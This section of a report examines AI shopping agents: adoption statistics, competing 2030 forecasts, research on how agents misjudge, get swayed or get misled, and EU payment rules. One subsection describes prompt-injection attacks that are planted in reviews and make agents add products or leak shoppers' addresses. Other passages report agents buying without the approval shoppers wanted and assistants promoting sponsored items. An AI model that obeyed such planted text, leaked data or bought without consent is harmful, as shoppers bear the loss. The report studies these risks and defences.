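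Manic's figure of one Black Friday order in 6,150 fits with Stripe's figure of one dollar in 2,000. On Forter's network, the average order is $218 through an agent and $98 for a direct purchase. If the same is true at Stripe, its figure works out at about one order in 4,400, and any growth in Stripe's total payments would bring that closer to Manic's figure.

Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives a much higher share, 0.4% of online orders and 0.2% of their value. In the same article, agents' orders are more than twice as large as other people's, so 0.4% of orders should make up about 0.9% of the value, not 0.2%. The shares and the order sizes therefore probably come from different groups of shops, or from different definitions of an agent's order.

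| What it measures | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Black Friday shoppers who used AI to choose | more than half | Manic |
| Online spending that AI influences, worldwide (forecast) | 21% | TMTPost |
| Shoppers who started with AI | 20% | The Agile Brand Guide |
| Orders that agents placed | 0.4% | Huxiu |
| Payments through Stripe that agents made, by value | about 0.05% | Landymore |
| Black Friday orders that agents placed | about 0.02% | Manic |

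*AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (International Business Times, 2026) reports only that autonomous agents made less than 1% of transactions, which is consistent with all the lower figures.

The true share could be somewhat higher than the counts suggest, because an agent that fills in an ordinary checkout form can be mistaken for a person. But even if Stripe missed nine in ten agent orders, the share would be half a percent. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, called agent shopping "a three-month-old technology" and said that people who use it "seem to be coming back". He didn't say how many return, which would be the most useful figure for forecasting routine use.

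### ChatGPT's checkout and the arrival of Muse

A year earlier, ChatGPT was the obvious candidate to bring agent shopping to a mass audience. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout and the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. Users in the United States could buy from shops on Etsy and Shopify without leaving the chat. Retail Systems' *AI agents could drive ‘£29bn in e-commerce sales’ by 2030* reports that OpenAI later added Walmart and agreed to let users pay with PayPal.

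Of the agents' orders Forter counted in the week of 7 September 2026, 85% went through protocols such as OpenAI's. By the week of 23 November, that share had fallen to 20%, and the other 80% went through shops' ordinary web pages, where the agent clicks and types as a person would.

Still, orders through protocols apparently grew. Agents' orders on Forter's network rose sixteenfold between the start of September and the end of November. If agents placed 100 orders a week in early September, 85 of them through a protocol, they would have placed about 1,600 a week in late November, with 320 through a protocol and 1,280 through shops' pages. Orders through protocols would have almost quadrupled, with some help from the holiday season, while orders through shops' pages would have grown about 85-fold.

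Most of that growth came from Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in September. Forter first detected it in the week of 21 September. By the last week of November, it placed 53% of agents' orders, ahead of xAI's Grok with 19% and ChatGPT with 18%. *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people had downloaded Muse 20 million times and that it was the most popular free app in the United States.

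This supports what Mastercard's head of product told Roberts in October about personal agents, such as Muse and OpenAI's Dots, overtaking the protocols. Some shops are also making things easier for agents. *Walmart Turns to Meta's Muse to Power Black Friday* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a connection that lets Walmart's customers use Muse to find deals.

Agents also browse much more than they buy. *Muse Powers 70% Of Agentic Cyber Week Traffic* (Prior, 2026) reports that the security company HUMAN attributed roughly 70% of agents' activity on retail sites to Muse. This is compatible with Forter's figure of 53% of orders, because an agent that visits twenty shops to compare prices will order from one at most. *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that traffic from shopping agents on commercetools' platform quadrupled in a month, again mainly because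 of personal agents.

Muse may not stay free in its present form. Landymore writes that agents cost more to run than chatbots and that Meta hopes to cover this with fees on the purchases agents make. If few users let Muse buy anything, Meta would have to find the money elsewhere or limit what Muse does.

In a Salesforce survey of 501 Australians, 37% had tried a personal AI agent, according to Dynamic Business' *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week*. They may have used it only to book a table or sort out a calendar, so the survey is weak evidence of how many people buy through agents.

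### What people buy with agents so far

Agents' orders don't look much like the groceries and subscriptions that Mastercard expects people to delegate first. Forter reports average orders of $509 for travel, $249 for physical goods, $132 for digital goods and $119 for food delivery. A minority of expensive orders raises the overall average, since 72% of agents' orders over the last 90 days were under $200. Still, only 26% were under $50.

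Huxiu's article attributes this to the time an agent saves. Ordering a packet of tissues takes a minute, so there is little reason to use an agent, but choosing a $2,000 computer or planning a trip abroad takes hours. The article also argues that AI may change how people decide what to buy without ever taking over the payment, because online shops have already made paying easy.

That is a good argument against assuming that assisted shopping naturally leads to delegated purchases. A shopper who has found the right running shoes with an AI's help saves perhaps a minute by letting it pay. The argument is weaker for repeat purchases such as dog food, where the shopper has to remember to reorder before running out. But agents would have to prove reliable at these purchases, and a few months of holiday shopping is a poor test of that.

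Mastercard's forecast of £370 billion from 300 million people comes to about £1,230, or roughly $1,650, per person a year. At $218 an order, each person's agent would buy something seven or eight times a year, which few people would call routine. For agent shopping to become routine, either the average order would have to fall a long way as people hand over their household shopping, or spending would have to be higher than Mastercard forecasts.

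### Rival forecasts for 2030

Other companies expect agents to handle much more money by 2030, and so did Mastercard a year earlier. According to Retail Insider's *AI becoming increasingly more critical for retailers*, Mastercard's 2025 report on agentic commerce projected a market of $1.7 trillion. Mastercard's newer forecast of £370 billion, or about $500 billion, is less than a third of that. The article doesn't explain how Mastercard arrived at the older figure or whether it came from another company.

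The two numbers may differ because the 2025 article describes agents that act for "people and businesses", while the £370 billion is consumer spending. If businesses' purchases made up most of the $1.7 trillion, Mastercard may not have changed its forecast.

Juniper Research, a British firm, forecasts that agentic commerce will grow from $8 billion in 2026 to $1.5 trillion in 2030, TechNode Global reports. It sees a lack of trust as the main obstacle and expects agents to mostly supplement rather than replace ordinary online checkouts in the near term. The consultancy McKinsey forecasts $3 trillion to $5 trillion worldwide. Its forecast for consumer retail in the United States is $900 billion to $1 trillion, according to PPC Land.

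The payment company Worldpay asked 2,000 British consumers what share of their online purchases they expected to make through AI agents by 2030. The average answer was around 7%, according to Retail Systems, and Worldpay converted this into spending of as much as £29 billion. That is almost exactly 7% of £416.75 billion, the forecast for all British online shopping that the trade press reported alongside Worldpay's figure.

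*Agentic Commerce*, a study by the consultancy BCG (Batra, Panjwani and colleagues, 2025), estimates that agents could assist with 55% of online spending in the United States and drive 18% autonomously. The estimates are based on a survey of about 2,500 consumers and official figures for online spending, and are not tied to a year.

| Forecast | Amount | Where | What it counts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
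| Mastercard, 2026 | £370 billion (about $500 billion) | world | "AI-driven" consumer spending | futurists' predictions, with no published calculation |
| Mastercard, 2025 (Retail Insider) | $1.7 trillion | not stated | agentic commerce, for people and businesses | not stated |
| Juniper Research (TechNode Global) | $1.5 trillion | not stated | value of agentic commerce transactions | not stated |
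| McKinsey (PPC Land) | $3 trillion to $5 trillion | world | revenue that agents "orchestrate" | not stated |
| McKinsey (PPC Land) | $900 billion to $1 trillion | US consumer retail | revenue that agents "orchestrate" | not stated |
| Worldpay (Retail Systems) | up to £29 billion | UK | online purchases through agents | shoppers' own expectations |
| BCG (Batra and colleagues) | $1.3 trillion, of which $0.4 trillion autonomous | US, no set year | spending that agents assist or drive | survey applied to 2024 spending |

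Like Mastercard, the other forecasters advise or supply businesses that are deciding whether to invest in agent shopping. Juniper also ranked companies that provide technology for agent payments, placing Mastercard first, Visa second and Stripe third.

### Why the totals are so far apart

The BCG study's estimates of shopping through AI agents vary widely with the definition, even though they all come from the same survey and the same $2.3 trillion of American online spending. The total is $1.3 trillion if agents' help with searching and comparing counts. It is $0.4 trillion if the agent must choose and pay with little or no human input, and $0.2 trillion if the agent must also pick the best card or other payment method.

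"Orchestrate" is probably one of the broader definitions. An agent that plans a family holiday could be said to orchestrate the flights, hotel and hire car even if a parent books all three. If McKinsey counts that €3,000 trip and a stricter forecaster doesn't, their totals will differ by €3,000 even if they agree about everything the family does.

A forecast of agents' revenue can also differ from one about consumers because it includes trade between firms, where a single order of steel could be worth more than thousands of household orders. A figure for the United States also can't be compared directly with a worldwide one, though headlines often leave out the location.

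Worldpay's forecast is easier to compare with Mastercard's because both can be expressed as a share of British online shopping. If one in ten shoppers spent £1,230 a year through an agent, that would be a little under 2% of the total, about a quarter of Worldpay's 7%. For one in ten shoppers to reach 7%, they would each have to make 70% of their online purchases through agents. Mastercard expects Britain to be ahead of the world average, though, which would make the difference between the forecasts smaller.

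The 7% also depends on what people had in mind when they answered. In the same survey, only 6% trusted an AI to buy without checking with them first, while 60% wanted to review every transaction. Most of Worldpay's £29 billion would therefore be purchases that the customer approves. Shoppers also predict their own habits imperfectly, and those who had never used an agent were guessing.

### What could hold agents back

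Batra and colleagues asked the 2,051 people in their survey who were willing to use AI for shopping what would matter most in deciding whether to let an agent buy on its own. About half (51%) chose familiarity with the brand or product, and 46% chose being able to return the purchase or cancel it for a full refund. Fewer chose a low price (41%), little harm if the agent makes a mistake (40%) or buying the product often (32%).

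A repeat order of pet food meets all of these conditions, while a first sofa meets almost none. So the study expects agents to start with household supplies, food delivery, toiletries, non-prescription medicines and pet food. It expects cars, designer jewellery and other luxury, complicated or risky goods to lag, along with products that take a long time to arrive or that few shops sell online.

Forter's holiday orders suggest the opposite, at least on price. People may say they would begin with cheap, familiar things because that sounds sensible, then find that an agent is more useful for a flight. Or a person may have given final approval to many of the expensive orders, in which case they don't contradict the answers, which were about agents buying on their own. Forter's data can't show which explanation is right without a count of approvals.

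The study lists other obstacles on the customer's side. Many people don't know what agents can do, and news about AI errors or data leaks makes them less willing to find out. Subscriptions or extra fees could put off others. Cost could become important even for a free agent such as Muse, if Meta's fees on purchases lead shops to charge more.

In the survey, 42% of people said they would let an agent shop entirely on their behalf for at least one type of product. This is higher than BCG's 18%, which is a share of spending, because someone who would let an agent buy dishwasher tablets may still buy their own furniture. Both figures estimate what people were willing to do in July 2025. In November 2026, agents were still placing at most a few orders in every thousand.

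### How fast use would have to grow

To go from $8 billion to $1.5 trillion in four years, the total has to grow 187.5-fold. If it multiplies by the same factor each year, that factor is the fourth root of 187.5, or about 3.7:

| Year | Juniper's path at a constant rate |
|---|---|
| 2026 | $8 billion |
| 2027 | $30 billion |
| 2028 | $110 billion |
| 2029 | $405 billion |
| 2030 | $1,500 billion |

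Almost three-quarters of the final amount would be added in the last year. A forecast with the right growth rate but a date off by one year would miss by more than a trillion dollars. On this path, spending would pass Mastercard's £370 billion early in 2030, so the two forecasts are less than a year apart even though one is three times the other.

Juniper's starting figure of $8 billion looks high if it refers to delegated purchases. It averages about $150 million a week. Salesforce expected people worldwide to spend $357 billion online in the week to Cyber Monday. At Stripe's figure of 0.05%, agents would account for about $180 million of that. The busiest week of the year would then be only slightly above Juniper's weekly average, although agents' orders had been a small fraction of that level as recently as September. Juniper may include purchases that Stripe doesn't count, or its starting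 figure may be too high. From $2 billion, spending would have to multiply by 5.2 every year to reach the same total.

Nobody has published the number of people who regularly buy through agents. Adobe's total of $48.6 billion in online spending over the five days to Cyber Monday gives a rough limit for the United States. At $98 an order, that is about 500 million orders. Agents would have placed around 80,000 of them at Manic's rate and two million at Huxiu's. Stripe's $20 million alone would be some 90,000 orders, so Manic's rate is probably too low.

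If each order came from a different person, between 100,000 and two million Americans bought something through an agent that week. Some were surely trying it for the first time, and some regular users bought nothing that week. Including other countries would raise the total, perhaps considerably because of China, where Mastercard expects early adoption. The table below uses these limits and adds Muse's downloads as a generous alternative.

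| Starting number in 2026 | Yearly growth needed to reach 300 million in 2030 |
|---|---|
| 100,000 (low estimate of US buyers) | 7.4-fold |
| 2 million (high estimate of US buyers) | 3.5-fold |
| 20 million (all downloads of Muse) | just under twofold |

Orders through agents have already grown faster than any of these rates, reaching 197 times the previous year's number on Forter's network. But Huxiu's article rightly warns against such multiples. When the base is tiny, one popular new app or better detection of agents can multiply the total many times. The figure also changes quickly. Faisal's article on 30 November still gave it as 115. For agent shopping to keep tripling or quadrupling for four years, people who don't download new apps within three months of release would have to start shopping through agents too.

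Adobe's data also cover an older payment method, "buy now, pay later", which lets shoppers split the cost of a purchase into instalments at the checkout. On Cyber Monday, Americans used it for $1.10 billion of spending, or 7% of the day's total. Worldpay forecasts the same share for agents in Britain by 2030. Klarna, one of the best-known providers of buy now, pay later, started in 2005. This kind of payment has an obvious benefit and requires little trust in software, yet it has taken two decades to reach 7% on the biggest online shopping day of the year. In 2026 this kind of payment grew more slowly than online spending as a whole.

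Shopping by phone has spread much further. Phones and other mobile devices accounted for 59% of online sales on Cyber Monday, up from 54.3% three years earlier. People had already bought phones for other reasons, so shops only had to make their websites work on a small screen. Similarly, hundreds of millions of people already use AI assistants for other things and could start buying through them without installing anything. This is the best reason to expect agents to spread faster than instalment payments did.

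### How earlier forecasts turned out

In its sales presentation, Mastercard forecast that AI agents would handle up to 20% of "eCommerce tasks" in 2025. If a task is a purchase, that was far too high. Even if agents placed 0.4% of orders in November 2026, Forter's growth figure would mean that they placed fewer than one in 40,000 a year earlier. But if a task can be a product recommendation, the forecast matches Salesforce's figure of 20% of orders "influenced" by AI that season.

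Shopping by voice is a closer parallel to the present forecasts. In 2018 the consultancy OC&C forecast that Americans' purchases through voice assistants, such as Amazon's Alexa, would rise from $2 billion to $40 billion by 2022. Spending would have had to roughly double every year, which is slower growth than Juniper forecasts for agents. Millions of people had Alexa devices, but they used them for music and timers. In the summer of 2018, the technology news site The Information reported that only about 2% of people with the devices had bought anything by voice that year, and that about nine in ten of those buyers hadn't done it again.

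Agents avoid some of Alexa's weaknesses. A voice assistant couldn't easily show pictures or compare ten pairs of shoes, whereas Muse can do both and then fill in the checkout form. Still, the 2018 figures are a reason to watch repeat purchases more closely than downloads. If Stripe published the share of its agent customers who bought again within a month, observers could tell fairly early whether agents were following the same course as Alexa.

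Forecasts about AI in general, by contrast, have tended to be too low, according to Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who scored a set of them in October 2026. Anyone who assumes that agents in 2030 will make the same mistakes as agents in 2026 will probably underestimate them too. The Alexa figures are a more relevant precedent for whether people will let a much better agent spend their money, because most owners never asked Alexa to place an order even though it could already do so correctly.

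## How well do AI agents shop, and how can they be misled?

People will probably stop using an agent that often buys the wrong thing or pays too much. To find out how often agents make these mistakes, researchers have them shop in simulated stores. The researchers can change one detail, such as the order of the products, and see whether the agent buys something else.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that showed eight products from Amazon at a time, in two rows of four. Three AI models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each had to pick one to suit a typical person. For each of eight types of product, such as staplers and fitness watches, the researchers made 500 versions of the page with random changes to positions, prices, ratings and labels.

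Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) used AI agents as both buyers and sellers in *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft project. Up to 100 buying agents looked for a Mexican meal or a contractor, and up to 300 selling agents answered their questions and made offers. A purchase counted as satisfactory only if it included everything the customer had asked for, such as free parking.

Agents follow simple instructions well. When Allouah and colleagues set a budget or asked for a particular colour or brand, the latest models almost never failed. They were worse at spotting small advantages without a hint. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%.

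Newer models can handle much larger shops. In *Agentic Commerce World*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on a catalogue of 785,022 products. On the buying tasks, Gemini 3.6 Flash earned 89% of the available credit and GPT-5.6 Sol 86%. These scores include credit for partly finished tasks, so they aren't the share of purchases that went right. In a separate set of 200 buying and selling tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.6% but got full credit on only 137. Its main fault in 28 of the other 63 was poor evidence, such as not checking a claim against the right record. The choice itself was the main fault in only eight.

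### Misreading what the buyer wants

Suppose the Limassol shopper has wide feet but doesn't mention them when asking for running shoes. The agent could find this out by checking past orders or asking. If it does neither, it may buy a pair that matches the request but is so narrow that it hurts to run in.

*EComAgentBench* (2026) tests how well agents work out wishes the buyer hasn't fully stated. Claude Opus 4.6 got between 46% and 68% right, depending on the kind of wish, and GPT-5.4 got between 37% and 61%. Opus 4.6 searched at length and asked its first question about halfway through the task, while GPT-5.4 asked almost immediately but searched less. Asking early therefore doesn't guarantee a good result, and an agent may ask better questions after seeing what is available.

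An agent can also match a shopper's taste and still buy something the shopper doesn't need. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded employees' belongings after interviewing each owner for less than ten minutes. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

Agents can also err by buying a suitable product without asking when the shopper would have wanted a say. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked 15 people to put themselves in the place of shoppers described in profiles and decide whether an agent should buy, ask first or leave the offer alone. The offers were for clothing and hotels, and most answers were "ask first". Given such offers, sixteen models often bought when the people would have wanted to confirm, some even after reporting that important information was missing. When the only problem was that the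 seller had no ratings, some models bought at least 93% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro never did.

The models were told that the shopper didn't want unnecessary interruptions, which made them more likely to buy. But a shopper who wants to delegate fully would probably give similar instructions.

People also disagreed about when an agent should ask. A simple program trained on 30 to 40 of one person's answers predicted that person's other answers better than any combination of model and instructions that Shimizu and colleagues tried. But what it learned about clothes didn't carry over to hotels. A shopper might have to approve or reject dozens of purchases of each kind before an agent asked at the right times.

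A shopper's mistakes can mislead an agent too. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had ten models look up made-up facts, sometimes after the user had suggested a wrong answer. The suggestion cut GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 percentage points but didn't lower Claude Opus 5's. These weren't shopping tasks, but a shopper who wrongly tells an agent that a shoe is waterproof could mislead it in a similar way.

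### Favouring a product for its position or wording

Two shops offer the same running shoes, one for €89 and the other for €84. The agent opens the first result, finds that the shoes match the request, and pays €89.

In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, all three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. Claude Sonnet 4 had a 4.5% chance of choosing a product in the bottom right corner, and moving that product to the middle of the top row raised the chance about fivefold. An instruction to ignore position barely helped.

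The researchers expressed this preference in terms of price. Their statistical model gives each product a score, and a higher score means a higher chance of selection. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224 to the score, and the price lowers it by 1.623 times the price's natural logarithm. Being in the top row therefore offsets a price about 2.1 times as high (e^(1.224/1.623)). The figure is about 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and 1.17 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

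Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) report a much smaller effect in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They offered models two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines with matching ratings and specifications, and raised the price of one until the model chose it only half the time. For models that responded normally to price, the first position was worth at most 3.2%. The effect was probably smaller because the products were easier to compare. When two products differ only in price, the cheaper one is the obvious choice, but position can matter more when a model is choosing among eight different staplers.

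Newer models seem to have partly overcome this weakness. In a shopping test in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), changing the position hardly affected Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy. Order also had almost no effect on Xiao and Yu's ten models when they received all the evidence in full. But it mattered a lot when they had to search and choose which documents to open. When a document supporting the wrong answer came first, Claude Opus 5 chose that answer 26 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.6 Sol 45.5 points more often.

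The two models went wrong in different ways. Opus 5 never chose the wrong answer after opening the document that supported the right one, so it would have done better by reading more. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the wrong answer in 69% of cases even after opening that document. Each model could search or open a document only three times, and a shopping agent with a higher limit might do better. Still, real shopping involves the same kind of search, since an agent can't open every product page on the web.

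Bansal and colleagues found a related problem with offers that arrive one after another. The order of businesses in a list made no difference to most of the stronger models, but all the models strongly favoured the first business to make an offer. They accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely took the third. This harms the buyer only when a later offer is better. But if agents usually stop at the first acceptable offer, a shop gains more by answering quickly than by cutting its price.

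Labels and sales phrases also affect what agents choose. In the mock shop, an "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%.

Phrases such as "best seller" also sway people, but usually less than they sway AI agents. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models and 30 people the same choices between two products. Adding such a phrase made people 9.9 percentage points more likely to choose a product, compared with 13 points for GPT-5 and 37 for Claude Sonnet 4. A higher rating made people 5 points more likely to choose a product, compared with 62 points for GPT-5. Preferring better-rated products is often sensible, but ratings are a poor guide to quality, and an agent that relies on them so heavily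 gives sellers a strong reason to buy fake reviews.

Telling the agent what matters to the shopper can reduce the effect of sales phrases. When Cherep and colleagues told models that the user distrusted experts, expert recommendations had almost no effect on the models' choices. However, the models tended to put one stated preference above everything else, so a shopper who mentions only a tight budget could end up with cheap, badly rated shoes.

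Sellers can also influence AI agents by rewording a product description without lying. Allouah and colleagues told an AI model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent without inventing features. On average, the product's share of sales rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Most of the rewrites made no clear difference, but one raised the share by 23.6 points.

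### Believing a seller's false claims

False information can mislead an agent even if it weighs that information sensibly. For example, if a shop falsely describes ordinary running shoes as waterproof, an agent looking for winter shoes might choose them over an honest competitor's.

Bansal and colleagues let some businesses invent awards and customer numbers, or spread fear about their competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. GPT-4o and two smaller models paid the dishonest businesses more. These results are encouraging for the stronger models, but the claims were crude, with phrases such as "#1 RATED". A false claim that shoes are waterproof, listed among ten true features, would be much harder to spot because an agent can't test the shoes.

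An agent could check the claim against the manufacturer's website or independent reviews, but in Fan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol got this kind of checking wrong more often than any other kind.

Sellers' AI agents may add to the problem. In the simulated marketplace of *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), AI merchants write their own listings and buyers prefer listings with more desirable features, so a merchant can win sales by making features up. The researchers built this preference into the simulation, so it explains why a merchant might lie but doesn't measure how easily real agents are fooled.

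*Toolflation* (2026) studies selling agents in a simulated market for software tools. With one of the five models tested, the final tool descriptions contained several times as many unsupported claims as the originals. The descriptions stayed close to the originals with the other four models, so competition between selling agents doesn't always lead to false advertising.

### Obeying planted instructions

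Instructions placed in the text of a web page can mislead an AI shopping agent, which is called prompt injection. For example, a customer review of running shoes could contain an instruction for AI agents to add another product to the order. A person would ignore it, but an agent might follow it. This can work because the agent receives the shopper's request and the page's text together and has no reliable way to tell which parts are instructions.

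In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two web agents, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 3,168 runs under attack. In the main type of attack, they planted text only where an ordinary reviewer or seller could put it. These attacks succeeded 42% to 69% of the time, depending on the agent and model. Some aimed to make the agent buy something unwanted, alter an order or reveal personal information.

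About half of the attacks on shoppers worked, and they usually didn't disrupt the original task. The Limassol shopper might receive the right shoes and not notice until later that the agent had also given away their address. A shop that checks only whether orders arrive would also miss the leak.

These percentages don't measure how often shoppers will encounter such attacks. The researchers chose attacks that had worked reliably in trial runs, and most product pages contain no attacks. Companies that run popular agents may also have added defences that the tested software lacked. In Bansal and colleagues' marketplace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted planted instructions almost completely, while some weaker models sent all their payments to the attacker. Neither experiment included models released in 2026, or Meta's Muse.

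### Bargaining between agents

If agents negotiate prices on a large scale, as Mastercard's report expects, the quality of a shopper's agent could affect the price of everything it buys.

The best evidence comes from Project Deal, because it involved real people and their belongings. Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each to spend, and Claude agents bought and sold for them without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three practice markets alongside the real one. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

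For the same item, buyers using the stronger model, Opus, paid $2.45 less on average than buyers using Haiku, and sellers using Opus got $2.68 more. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

The buyer's difference was about 12% of the average price, which was $20.05. Mastercard's forecast implies £1,230 a year for each user, and 12% of that would be about £150. Few shoppers would lose that much, because supermarkets and most online shops have fixed prices, unlike a market for second-hand bikes. But if ordinary shops start to negotiate, the difference could become noticeable. A company with a strong selling agent would also do better against shoppers using free, weaker agents.

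Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to prices in Project Deal, so better instructions may not make up for a weak agent.

Other experiments had less consistent results. According to *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), earlier research on bargaining in consumer markets found large differences between models and cases of overspending. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) studies this kind of bargaining. However, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and its results. Buyers did worse with every model when there was only one seller.

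Agents can also bargain for too long. In the simulated supply contracts of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents reached a deal 99.4% of the time when the seller opened, but they took about three rounds, twice as many as ideal bargainers would need. With the cost of delay subtracted, they achieved 66% of the possible value, compared with 93% for ideal bargainers. Delay could be expensive for a factory waiting for parts, though it matters little to someone whose agent haggles over shoes overnight. Lindkvist's idea that companies' agents can haggle for as long as needed doesn't account for this cost.

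### Do agents save buyers money?

In principle, an agent can compare hundreds of offers, read every return policy and ignore a countdown clock. The experiments partly support this.

Agents do look for low prices. In Cherep and colleagues' tests, a lower price made people 9.4 percentage points more likely to choose a product, and it made most models 15 to 34 points more likely to. When two products had the same rating, the effect on GPT-5 rose to 75.5 points. Someone buying dishwasher tablets probably wants an agent to favor the lower price, because the brands are much alike.

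AI agents are also hard to rush into buying. Buecheler and colleagues found that the message "Only a few left in stock" offset a price increase of at most 2% for any model that took the task seriously, and Claude Sonnet usually avoided the product with that message. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, similar labels had little effect or made the models less likely to choose a product. This is the clearest evidence that an agent could protect people from impulse purchases, although not if the shopper sees the message and tells the agent to buy.

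Agents also notice some terms of sale. The models Cherep and colleagues tested were less likely to choose a product when the page said it couldn't be returned. But that notice was one short sentence below the product's name, much easier to find than a restocking fee on the last page of a contract.

In Bansal and colleagues' marketplace, agents from the leading companies did better than a buyer who picked the cheapest place with the right menu without checking for things like parking. When a perfect search gave them the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to buyers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, which probably hurt it. Most models still contacted only a few of the businesses.

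The agents' high scores in Fan and colleagues' huge catalogue suggest that 2026 models search much better. But the shop gave these agents tools for filtering and sorting, which may explain part of the improvement.

Few studies compare AI buyers with human ones. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares simulated markets with a 2011 experiment that used human buyers and sellers. In one version of the market, human buyers earned 1.21 points per round and AI buyers earned between 1.61 and 6.23, depending on the set-up. In another, human buyers earned 2.18 and some AI buyers earned only 1.33. The sellers in the simulations were also AI agents, so some AI buyers may have done well because the sellers were lenient.

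None of these experiments measured how much an ordinary household saves by shopping through an agent. In Project Deal, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service, but they were volunteers who worked for an AI company. A fairer test would give agents to half of a large group of shoppers and compare the two halves' grocery bills and returns after three months.

### What spending limits and final approval can prevent

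A spending limit reduces the damage from almost any mistake, but it doesn't make the agent choose better. Final approval lets the shopper catch mistakes that are visible on screen.

| What goes wrong | Spending limit | Final approval |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks the wrong size | caps the loss | works if the shopper checks the size |
| It buys the €89 pair instead of the €84 pair | no help if the limit is €100 | works only if the shopper knows about the cheaper pair |
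| It believes that the shoes are waterproof | caps the loss | seldom works, because the shopper reads the same claim |
| A planted instruction adds a product | caps the loss | works if the screen shows the whole basket |
| A planted instruction extracts the shopper's address | no help | no help if it happens before the payment |
| It bargains badly | sets a maximum price | works only if the shopper knows a fair price |

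A list of permitted shops keeps the agent from buying from an unknown seller, which a maximum price can't do. It gives less protection on a large marketplace, where thousands of sellers and reviewers can add text to the pages. Token limits and Verifiable Intent can enforce a maximum price and a list of shops, but they can't ensure that the agent chooses good shoes.

Approving purchases also takes attention. A shopper who has to confirm every packet of coffee may start tapping "Buy" without looking, and so lose both the convenience of delegation and the protection of a check. Having the agent ask only about unusual purchases would be a reasonable compromise, but Shimizu and colleagues' tests show that many models are bad at recognising them.

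People can fail to notice when an AI agent gets them a bad deal. After Project Deal, participants saw the results of all four markets and rated the deals made by Opus and Haiku as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was neutral. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results from Haiku, the weaker model.

Approval is weaker still if the assistant itself is trying to sell something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people made their own final choice of e-book, with the help of either a chat assistant or an ordinary search page. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises the two experiments, which had 2,012 participants. It reports that assistants that actively promoted randomly chosen sponsored books got far more people to pick them than prominent placement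 in search results did. When later offered a dollar in place of the book, people showed no clear sign of valuing the sponsored books less.

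## Who bears the loss when an agent makes a wrong purchase?

When an agent buys the wrong thing, the cost falls on the customer, the customer's bank, the shop or the company that runs the agent. In Cyprus, EU payment law determines whether the bank must refund the payment, and EU consumer law determines whether the shop must take the goods back, though lawmakers wrote both with human shoppers in mind.

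The current payment rules come from the EU's second Payment Services Directive of 2015, which Cyprus has written into national law. A new Payment Services Regulation will replace most of them. Its agreed text (Council of the EU, 2026) keeps the central test that a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, but it usually owes nothing for an authorised one, however bad the purchase was.

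### Approving an amount and a shop

For most online payments, strong customer authentication requires two proofs of identity, and the bank must also tie the approval to a specific amount and payee. If the Limassol shopper uses a fingerprint to approve €89 for one shoe shop, a criminal can't turn that approval into €890 for another, but the shopper's own agent can't use it to buy the same shoes for €84 elsewhere either.

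A shopper who approves each basket easily meets this requirement. Visa's tests with Bank of Cyprus and others seem to have worked this way, since CBN reports that each payment was linked to a verified user and "their explicit instruction". But if a shopper lets an agent choose among three shops, at any price up to €100, the shopper has not approved a specific amount or payee.

Existing rules offer some ways around this, but none gives an agent a free choice of shop and price:

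- A customer can give one shop a mandate to collect later payments, as with a streaming subscription. The bank authenticates the customer when they set up the mandate, and the shop then collects the money without them. This suits a monthly coffee order from one roaster, but an agent that wants to switch to a cheaper roaster needs a new mandate.
- For hotels, car hire and fuel, the bank can block a precise amount that the customer has agreed to, then release what isn't needed. This allows for an uncertain price but not an uncertain shop, and €100 could stay blocked for weeks while the agent waits for a sale.
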